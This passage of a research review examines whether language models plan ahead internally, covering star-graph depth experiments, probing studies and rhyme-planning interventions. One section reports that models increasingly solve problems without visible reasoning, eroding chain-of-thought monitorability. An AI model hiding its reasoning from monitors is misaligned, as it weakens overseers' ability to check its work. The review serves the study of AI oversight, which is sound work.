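The path-star result applies to language only if language poses the same obstacles. In the original puzzle, each token after the choice of path can be predicted with one lookup, every graph has the same shape, and only the answer counts in training. Changing any one of these conditions can make the puzzle learnable. Ordinary text rarely meets all three. It contains short stories as well as long ones, revelations that readers could have guessed, and early hints that partly reveal what is coming.

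Some results also directly contradict the slogan. A small transformer learned to prepare for later tokens in Wu and colleagues' sine task, where no cheat was available. Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right models learned the path-star puzzle itself. The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests that the slogan is wrong, although the model's developers trained it with more than next-token prediction.

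Frydenlund calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. That is fair, but it is too harsh on the narrower argument. His remedies stop working on larger graphs, and the left-to-right models of Trainin and colleagues needed rapidly increasing amounts of data. Huang and colleagues kept the data and model size the same, and predicting one extra token took the model from guessing to a perfect score. Next-token training can therefore be a very inefficient way to learn a computation about the future when an easier rule predicts most of the text.

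### Is tracing back from the target planning?

A model that works from 7 to 2 to 8 before writing "8" is looking ahead, in the sense used in the chess studies. It isn't searching, because only one path leads back from the target, so there are no alternatives to compare. It also doesn't choose a goal, since the prompt supplies the target, whereas a rhyming model has to pick its own.

Working backwards from a goal is a normal way to plan, and the Sokoban networks did it too, but a path-star graph never requires a model to replace a failed route. Trainin and colleagues built a version with junctions at both ends, so a model tracing back from the target also has to choose a path. But they had to supply a node in the middle of the route to make the answer unique, and their diffusion model worked outwards from that node.

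Frydenlund doubts that the puzzle tests planning. In his experiments with lists of first and last nodes, the models only had to follow an arm from one known end to the other, with no choice to make, and they still failed. He concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges.

GPT-2 Large's results on the first node alone support him. In that version the model writes only one node, so it has no later output to plan for. The task has the same form as finding someone's great-grandmother from a shuffled list of mother-daughter pairs. GPT-2 Large still scored no better than chance, so an inability to chain lookups can explain its failure on the full puzzle, whether or not it could plan.

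## How many steps ahead language models plan without writing them down

The shortest arms GPT-2 Large failed on had five nodes, counting the start, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's result leaves open whether a model could learn to handle shorter ones. *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) lengthens the arms one node at a time to find the length at which each of several models, from a tiny transformer to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, stops choosing the right arm.

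### Measuring depth on a star graph

The team used path-star graphs, in which k branches of m nodes each extend from a source node. The model had to reply with only the first node on the path from the source to the target.

Depth, m, is the number of edges between source and target. With m = 3, the path runs from the source through nodes a and b to the target. A model that starts from the target has to look up b and then a, which is next to the source. The paper counts this as three planning steps, but it takes only two lookups. Each depth reported below likewise takes one fewer lookup than its number of edges. The team left out m = 2, where a single lookup gives the answer.

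To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the team rescaled accuracy:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing model scores 0. The team tested each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They counted a model as succeeding at a depth if it beat chance with at least one of these branch counts, at a significance level of 0.00001. In each training run, all the graphs had the same depth and number of branches, so a model could not learn short branches first and then longer ones, the way Frydenlund's models did when the target was a random node.

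| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 graphs, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

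OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the team could only prompt it, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Among the models the team trained, GPT-4o planned only two steps further ahead than a model with 1.6 million parameters.

### Why deep graphs and wide graphs fail differently

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives chance accuracy. On graphs it could solve, accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. At a depth of four, the model instead memorised its training graphs, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance. With ten branches, it never learned to name a neighbour reliably, even at a depth of three.

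*The Depth Ceiling* therefore attributes the failure on wide graphs to limited capacity, and the failure on deep graphs to training that doesn't produce the method. Results from larger pretrained models fit this account. Qwen2.5 7B solved graphs with ten branches perfectly at a depth of three, but no graph at a depth of four. GPT-4o could learn graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in all) but not graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes), so the total size of the graph doesn't explain the difference.

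The team enlarged the small transformer from 8 layers to 32, from one attention head to eight, and from 128 dimensions to 512, changing one of these at a time. No version could handle ten branches or a depth of four, so "capacity" may be the wrong word for what the small model lacks. Pretrained models may cope with wide graphs because they have already learned to find matching items in a list, rather than because they are bigger.

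When the small transformer solved graphs with four or five branches, its attention went to the target in the early layers and then moved along the edges towards the source. On graphs it could not solve, it spread its attention evenly over the branches. The team did not intervene on these patterns, but Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in a transformer that had learned to trace the path backwards.

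### Carrying out a method and discovering it

Some models could follow longer paths than they could learn from directly. After training on five-step graphs, the best of them did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps. No model trained on six-step graphs did better than chance, even on six-step graphs.

On graphs deeper than those in its training, 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, as if it had started from the target and stopped too soon. A model that was guessing would have named the wrong neighbour of the source. This is a clear case of a computation that is only a few steps deep, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it. The larger models made proportionally fewer errors of this kind.

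The models no longer had this difficulty when they wrote the path down. The team trained them to list the nodes from the target back to the source, which the pretrained models learned within about 20 updates. Those models then solved graphs with a depth of 20 almost perfectly. The team also trained the small transformer to write the path, then removed the written nodes from its training one at a time. It then solved two-branch graphs at a depth of six in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached without this method. On graphs with three or more branches, the method did not get it past a depth of three.

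The ceiling is therefore mainly a limit on what a model learns when every problem is equally deep and training rewards only the final answer. *The Depth Ceiling* contrasts its results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mix of shallow and deep problems.

### How firm the ceiling is

Some of the failures are weak evidence. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs because of the cost, and it might have got past five steps with more data. At a depth of five, GPT-4o failed with four branches but succeeded with five and ten, while Qwen3 32B failed with two and three but succeeded with four and five. Fewer branches should not make the task harder, so success probably depends partly on luck in the training run, as it did when Frydenlund repeated his experiments.

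The strict threshold also understates GPT-5.4's ability. Without examples in the prompt, its skill on six-step graphs with ten branches was 0.17, or about 25 correct answers in 100. Guessing would give 10, and passing the test took 26. Its skill was also above zero for the other four numbers of branches, so its real limit without examples is probably at least six steps rather than five.

Counting whole steps also hides progress. Without examples, GPT-5.4 reached one step further than GPT-4o by the paper's measure, but average skill at a depth of four rose from about 0.22 to 0.86. GPT-5.4 had no training on the task, so the seven steps it reached with examples are a minimum for what it could learn.

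### Looking ahead while writing out the steps

Finding a path through a star graph requires a model to compute several steps before it writes its first word. Most tasks let a model write the steps as it goes, so it may not need to compute far ahead.

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how far ahead a model plans without writing the plan down. It used Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving coloured blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. Men and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which then completed about 60% of the hardest six-step plans. The analysis covered 400 problems that the models had solved. At the first step, a probe on Llama 2 identified the block involved in the sixth step with 51% accuracy. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps, and Men and colleagues concluded that the models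 encode a few short-term decisions in advance.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt states which block must end up on which, so a probe could often guess the last action from the goal alone. Men and colleagues also hid the blocks named in all earlier steps and then revealed one step at a time. In Vicuna, revealing step two raised the probability of the correct sixth decision by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence of look-ahead, but the revealed step was part of the written plan, and the model may have used it only to keep track of where the blocks were.

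Current models that write long chains of reasoning have a similarly short planning range. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 32B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained with reinforcement learning on 12 kinds of problem. They used probes to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the reasoning.

One problem asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and the model counts through the list in writing. In the specially trained model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, which is no better than chance, and 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3 32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. With one digit left, the model could have settled the answer by reading that digit in the prompt, but the probe's results showed no sign that it did. The probe probably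 did not miss a finished answer, because the models also did little better than chance on this problem without written reasoning.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. This early signal looks like a rough guess rather than the result of a plan. On almost every task, the probe's early predictions were correct less often than the model's immediate answers, and much less often than its answers after written reasoning.

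The probes for the next tokens also had a short range. In the specially trained model, only for the next two tokens was the correct token among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time, except on problems where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Predictions of the reasoning's length were good for the digit-counting problem, but that length depends on a list the model has already read. They were poor for a graph problem where the length depends on a path the model has not yet found.

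The models in these tests could write out their steps, so the results don't establish how far ahead they could work if they had to do so internally. For example, a model that will count digits in its written output gains little by counting them internally first.

### Ranges that depend on the task

The same kind of model can show a short or a long range, depending on what it has learned to do. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers of the GPT-3 Small design on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. A second network compressed all of a model's activations on the prompt into a single code A, and its final activation at each later token into a code B. The researchers then measured the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

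I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

In the grammar, this measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In path-finding it stayed high, and for paths of four nodes it was higher for the second unknown node than for the first. This doesn't necessarily mean a longer range, because the second unknown node is next to the goal, so a model that works backwards finds it first. A later token can therefore take less computation to predict than an earlier one.

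The fall in the grammar is not clear evidence against planning either, because a grammar allows many continuations and later tokens depend on choices the model makes along the way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare cases within one experiment, not as a measure of planning.

They also looked for traces of alternative paths in the model's activations. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model gave one correct path, its activations on the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy if the paths were short. For longer paths the ratio was 1.45, and the model solved only 60% of those graphs. With training to predict several tokens at once, the ratio was 6.3 for short paths and 1.8 for long ones.

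The model thus retains information about paths it doesn't take, which a search would require. But a model that only collected the edges near the start and the goal might retain the same information. No experiment changed the information about the unused path to see whether the model's choice changed, so there is no evidence here that the model compares the two paths.

### Events in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured planning distance in plot developments. Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the surrounding world. An event could have more than one label.

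At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events more accurately than guessing from the labels' overall frequency. This held for at least the next four events in all four models, and for the next nine in Gemma 4 31B.

A reader can also guess what kind of event is coming. An unresolved quarrel, for example, makes a later change in the characters' relationship likely, whether or not the model has planned one. Jung and colleagues therefore trained matching predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, without access to the models' activations. The probes significantly outperformed these predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That advantage is better evidence of internal preparation, although a stronger text predictor might remove it.

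Steering gave mixed results. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the researchers added the probe's direction for changes between characters at every token. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma, strong steering either way reduced the share and often ruined the text, although the probe had worked well in that model. Because the steering in OLMo lasted for the whole story, it may have made such events more or less likely in general rather than changed a plan for a particular one.

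### Why the distances cannot be compared

The figures of two tokens for reasoning, five to eight steps for graphs and four events for stories have different units and standards of success, so they don't establish how far ahead models plan in each task.

| Study | Unit of distance | Furthest positive result | What would count as a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Depth Ceiling* | Edges in a graph | 8, after training on depth 5 | The model picks the first node no better than chance |
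| Men and colleagues | Actions with blocks | 5 actions after the current one, with 51% accuracy | The probe does no better than a guess from the goal and the present arrangement |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens, or steps of written reasoning | About 2 tokens on most tasks | The probe cannot read the answer until the written reasoning has reached it |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Tokens | About 10 in the grammar, at a fifth of the initial strength | Information about later tokens disappears immediately after the next one |
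| Jung and colleagues | Story events | 4 or more by probe, but 1 beyond what the text predictors gave | The probe does no better than a predictor that sees only the text |

A story event can take up several sentences, so one event ahead may be a hundred tokens away. Predicting which of three broad kinds of change will happen there is also far easier than predicting the exact token. If Jung and colleagues had asked for the wording of the next event, the range would probably have shrunk to a few tokens.

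Success on a star graph is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe, because the model has to use the information to answer correctly. But as Qwen2.5 7B's errors on long branches show, failing the task is weaker evidence than a failed probe about what the model represents. The claim that a chess network looks seven moves ahead has the same problem of units.

### The limits are moving

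*The Depth Ceiling* suggests that models may have to write out complicated plans, which would let people or other software monitor them. More recent evidence makes this less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

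One of these changes is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in AISI's test with mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Minutes of human work can't be converted into lookups, because a hard problem may require a few good ideas and many short calculations that a network can run in parallel, rather than one long chain. Still, a limit measured on GPT-5.4 in April is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do internally.

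Better general training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence linking this ability to prediction accuracy, and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model can run its layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban networks can, which would give it more steps of computation before each token.

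Researchers can also train models directly to look ahead. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a transformer feed its activations back into itself for several steps before choosing certain tokens, and trained those steps to predict the tokens ahead. Accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. It stayed at 12.5% when the model had extra blank tokens to compute with but no training to look ahead. The gain on mazes was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

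## Future words that are encoded, and whether they shape the line

A language model's activations often contain information about words it will write several tokens later. Much of the early evidence for internal planning came from reading this information. But a probe can detect a future word even if the model isn't planning, because the text makes that word predictable or because it usually follows the word the model is about to write. The model may also never use the information that the probe detects.

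### Reading the word after next

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York". The activation at "in" has to produce "New", and the paper tested whether it also encodes "York".

The best method copied that one activation into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. The prompt was ten artificial tokens, tuned to bring out whatever information the activation held about later words. On 1,000 test positions, the model predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token most often follows another. Accuracy was highest for activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer.

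Some of this success came from the text rather than the activation. The method gave the model the correct tokens in between, so "New" was already in its input when it had to predict "York". Linear predictors given only the activation were right about a quarter of the time. The researchers also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text, and the method worked best on such text. It predicted the token after that correctly 95% of the time when GPT-J was over 90% confident of the next token, but only 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%. Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning.

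Wu and colleagues distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs in 2024 in response to results like this one. Besides comparing ordinary with myopic training, they measured how much next-token performance an ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens. They trained a second GPT-2 network that took all its information about earlier positions from the ordinary model, so its own computation could be used entirely for predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model therefore gives up almost no next-token performance for the sake of later tokens, as expected under the breadcrumbs account. However, the training texts were only 64 tokens long, which left few later tokens to prepare for.

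In 2026, Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Probes could read parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, so grammar did not depend on preparation. Of the properties they studied, only a passage's position in the story depended on it. A model that tracks this position is preparing for later tokens, but it has not selected any of them. However, the team's finding that look-ahead in Gemma 2 2B relies mostly on features for the next token is an average over ordinary text, so a rare plan, such as one for a rhyme, would hardly affect it.

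### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

The strongest claims based on probes alone came from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and tried to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
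- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The main experiments used eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes beat chance on all six properties and also worked on questions from a different dataset, though less well. For the properties tested across model sizes, the probes worked better on larger models of the same family, up to 72 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

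Much about an answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a difficult medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising the type of question. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes only with random guessing, which doesn't rule out this explanation. When Jung and colleagues compared their story probes with predictors that saw only the text, most of the apparent look-ahead disappeared.

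Two other results from the 2025 study look like signs of a plan but have simpler explanations. Models were poor at estimating the length of their own answers in tokens, although a probe predicted it well. Dong and colleagues took this to mean that models encode more of a plan than they can report. But the probe had trained on many of the model's answers, while the model had at most a few examples in its prompt. In the second result, probes for the story animal and for correctness became less accurate in the middle of an answer and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first outlines the answer, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the outline. However, they had trained these probes at the end of the prompt, and the same information may take a different form in the middle of a sentence.

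They left open whether the activations they probed influence the answer. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in April 2026 for the story animals. In the test described earlier, replacing the activations at the end of the prompt rarely produced the new animal, and in more than 70% of stories the original animal didn't change. The probes also worked less consistently than in the original study, scoring close to 0.6 on the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen-3 but below 0.5 on the other sizes.

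Llama-3 8B was the only model that both teams tested, and the replacement worked somewhat better in it than in the Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several representations could jointly determine the choice of animal, in which case all of them would have to be changed. Their result rules out the simple interpretation of the probe, that the model records its choice at the end of the prompt and later words depend on that record.

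### The rhyme at the line break

Couplets allow a more specific test, because the rhyme study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had reported that the model stored its choice of rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) looked for such a site in 14 open models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with ordinary text, where probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They then trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. The rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it from the line break far more accurately than probes predicted a word at the same distance in ordinary text.

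They tested whether this information was concentrated at the line break by comparing a probe there with one at the first token of the second line. The line-break probe's advantage in accuracy grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clear in the largest model of each family. One would conclude from the probes alone that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

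The interventions led to a different conclusion. The researchers wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model was completing the first version, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the second, then checked whether the couplet rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the new line ended "hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

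| Model | Replacing the last word of line one | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The rates of a few percent at the line break probably come from accidental rhymes, as in Qwen-3 0.6B, where the last word had even less effect. In controls on Qwen-3 32B and Gemma-3 27B, replacing the last word's activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the new rhyme.

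Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B represent the future rhyme at the line break but do not use it there. They take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The researchers suggest that the line break may contain a copy, which no later computation uses, only because it attends to that word.

### How Gemma-3 27B differs

When one layer was replaced at a time in Gemma-3 27B, the exception, changing the last word in the early layers changed the rhyme, but changing the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where the new rhyme appeared in 63% of completions. By then, changing the last word came too late, because information about the original rhyme had already moved to the line break.

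This experiment is limited by its size. It used only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions for each, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the pair. The 95% interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with the other models, whose intervals at the line break never went above 21%, but it leaves open how well the result holds for other rhymes. A second experiment, which used steering with ten rhyme sounds and 100 training prompts for each, is reassuring. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85–95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3 27B, but had no noticeable effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B.

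The team also found the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. They ranked heads by how much of their attention went from the line break to the last word, which was at least 95% for the top three. Patching any single head had no effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

A stricter version isolated the route through these heads in two runs:

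1. In the first run, the researchers changed only the last word's activation and recorded what each head then delivered to the line break.
2. In the second, they left the last word alone and inserted the recorded outputs of the five heads at the line break.

Patching five attention heads, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching random sets of heads or the feed-forward blocks had no effect. With fifteen heads, the effect fell to 32%, which the researchers take as a sign that the mechanism consists of just these five. But they chose that number using the same five pairs of lines, so a larger set of couplets might point to a slightly different group.

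*Where's the Plan?* measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-3 27B uses the sound at the line break to prepare the words in between. The paper also calls for tests of whether the model reads the line break in normal writing or only responds to it when someone inserts a different rhyme. The loss of control at the last word around layer 30 suggests that the model does read the line break in normal writing.

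It is also unclear why only this model has such a site. Gemma reads the comma and the line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and show no effect. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1 is more than twice as large. Jacopin also found that the line break had no influence on the rhyme in smaller open models, but *What's the plan?* reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since that paper counts a representation on the last word of the first line as planning, and nearly every model in the table can be steered there.

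### Choosing "an" before knowing the word is due

Hanna and Ameisen required more evidence of planning than a change in the final word. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B, beginning with tasks that require preparing only one token ahead. The article task had 458 nouns with descriptions, and 105 of the nouns needed "an". A model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the "an" cases are the real test. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

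When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models often named the expected noun, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time, so ignorance of the noun does not fully explain the failures. The researchers also supplied the wrong article or verb, which shows how readily a model changes its answer. In the dog task, the 14B and 32B models, unlike the small ones, often changed the number to fit the verb, writing "1" after "is" even when the sum gave a different answer. This is the reverse of backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to fit a later target.

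The earlier experiments on these models showed that features for "accountant" help produce "an" through intermediate features. But when Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the model often wrote the noun, though seldom with "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the noun's features don't promote the article directly. It also suggests that these features affect the article mainly where the sentence already calls for one, as the test prompts do.

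### Testing whether a line prepares for its rhyme

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not recall famous verse. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel was enough, as in "craze" and "page". After a line ending in "breath", it wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death."

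To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the couplets that a model had rhymed successfully and changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original sound's features by −3 and added those of another couplet's sound at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. This is a fairly strong effect, since the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

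Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two largest models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than unsteered lines sampled from the original prompt with some randomness. This resembles the change to "a powerful habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the different words do not necessarily suit the new rhyme better.

To check whether the wording written under steering prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers used the test described earlier, in which the model finishes both the original and the steered line, and kept steering it towards the new rhyme. For example, if the new sound is "-ight", the model should reach "night" more often from the steered line "Hope flickers in the dead of" than from the original "Hope flickers where the shadows". It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, so the steered wording prepared for that rhyme no better than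 wording written for a different one.

A second comparison seems to point the other way, suggesting that the original wording prepared for the original rhyme, but the result can be explained by how the researchers selected couplets. With steering switched off, the models returned to the original rhyme almost 100% of the time from the original line, but only about 60% of the time from the steered line. The researchers had kept only couplets in which the model succeeded in rhyming, so it had already completed the original line successfully, and the near-perfect score was built into the selection. The steered line was not selected this way, and 60% is what the 14B model achieves on couplets in general.

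This is good evidence against strong preparation, but the test could have missed a weak form. The method for finding rhyme features overlooked many of them, partly because Qwen-3 represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Steering also failed in more than half of cases, and if those lines were included in the comparison, they would have diluted any difference. In the 8B and 14B models, the small differences were in the direction expected from planning.

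### Looking back at the end of the line

The case against a plan is stronger because Hanna and Ameisen also worked out how the models rhyme without one. They traced up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, the 14B model follows the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The rhyme has little influence on how the model writes the beginning of the second line. As the line nears its end, features that usually appear two to four tokens before a line break become active. They direct attention heads back to the end of the first line, which the heads can find because other features mark it as the end of a line of verse. The heads bring the features for "-ayed" forward, and these promote "laid". In the rhyme study's terms, this is improvisation, with a mechanism that retrieves the sound shortly before the model uses it.

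Interventions supported each part of this account:

- **Features for an approaching line end.** Strengthening them early in the second line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing them reduced the rate of successful rhymes from 100% in the selected couplets to below 20%, although the text remained fluent.
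- **Features that mark the end of the first line.** Reversing these also brought the rate below 20%, because the heads could no longer find the rhyme.
- **The attention heads.** Diverting five of them from the end of the first line did less damage, with 20 to 30 percentage points more rhymes surviving than after the change to the line-end features. Other heads therefore probably help.

*Where's the Plan?* reached a compatible result for Qwen-3 with a different method. If the models retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line when they produce the rhyming word, changing that line's last word should change the rhyme, but changing the line break should not. A null result is much more convincing when researchers can also explain how the model does the task. This account does not explain why steering the first line changed words in the middle of the second. Some information about the sound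 may reach those words early, or the strong steering may just have disturbed the model.

### Preparation over a few words

In a small minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to do something closer to planning. For example, before ending a line with "in the night", the 14B model had an active feature for the word "night", not just for a sound. This feature could have helped the model choose "in the".

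Hanna and Ameisen also tested these features outside poetry, where the context did not require the word. They gave the models the openings of sentences from children's stories and strengthened the features for one word to between three and seven times their normal level. Without steering, one story continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" features strengthened, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream" features produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream".

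The researchers counted an output as a success only if it contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point, and led into the word with suitable new wording. Another language model judged coherence, agreeing with human judgments 80% of the time, and the researchers assessed the wording by hand. The success rate rose with model size but was still only about 10% for the 14B model, and it depended heavily on steering strength.

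These cases do meet the requirement that the words suit the target, over a distance of two or three tokens. But "in the night" and "recurring dream" are common phrases. A model could produce them by promoting any stored phrase that ends in the right word, and Hanna and Ameisen think this may be what happens. That would help the model lead up to a word, but it is far less than composing a whole line around it. They say these features may be part of an emerging mechanism, but that they are highly uncertain about this.

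### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their prediction error. Besides representing the coming word, a model needs a mechanism for producing context that fits it, and this mechanism differs from task to task. "Accountant" requires "an", singular "dog" requires "is", and "night" may require "in the". In the Qwen-3 models, these mechanisms seem to be separate, so a model that has learned one has not necessarily learned the others.

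The benefit of each link depends on how often it improves a prediction. Rhyming couplets are much rarer than articles in English text, and the late look-back already supplies the rhyme, so preparing the rest of the line would improve predictions only slightly more. A small model may have no capacity to spare for it. This would explain why Qwen-3 14B plans for an article but hardly at all for a rhyme.

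Teacher forcing may further reduce the incentive to plan. If a model in training wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" from there. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its errors, so Hanna and Ameisen expect such models to face more pressure to plan.

The evidence for these explanations is indirect. The steady improvement with size fits the first, but Hanna and Ameisen compared finished models and did not follow any of them through training. Rofin and colleagues followed their tiny story model through training and found that pre-caching began to shape the feature for story position only after a transition partway through. Their result covers one kind of preparation, in a model far simpler than Qwen-3.

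Comparing Qwen-3 models before and after instruction training gives little support to the idea that later training produces planning in general. The versions without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an", but the instruction-trained versions were much better at choosing "is" in the dog task, and only they eventually got it right consistently. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to practice, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction training includes a lot of mathematics. Instruction training changes many things at once, so a proper test would compare otherwise identical models, some trained on supplied text and others on text they generated themselves.

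## What a failed search proves, and how often one is reported

Researchers have used several methods to look for planning in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. One team concluded that it improvises a rhyme but plans some of its code. Another researcher first concluded that it settles its rhymes at one position, then later concluded that this was not the kind of position where Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan. The experiments used the same model, with or without instruction training, so most of the disagreement must come from the methods.

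### One couplet and sixty programs

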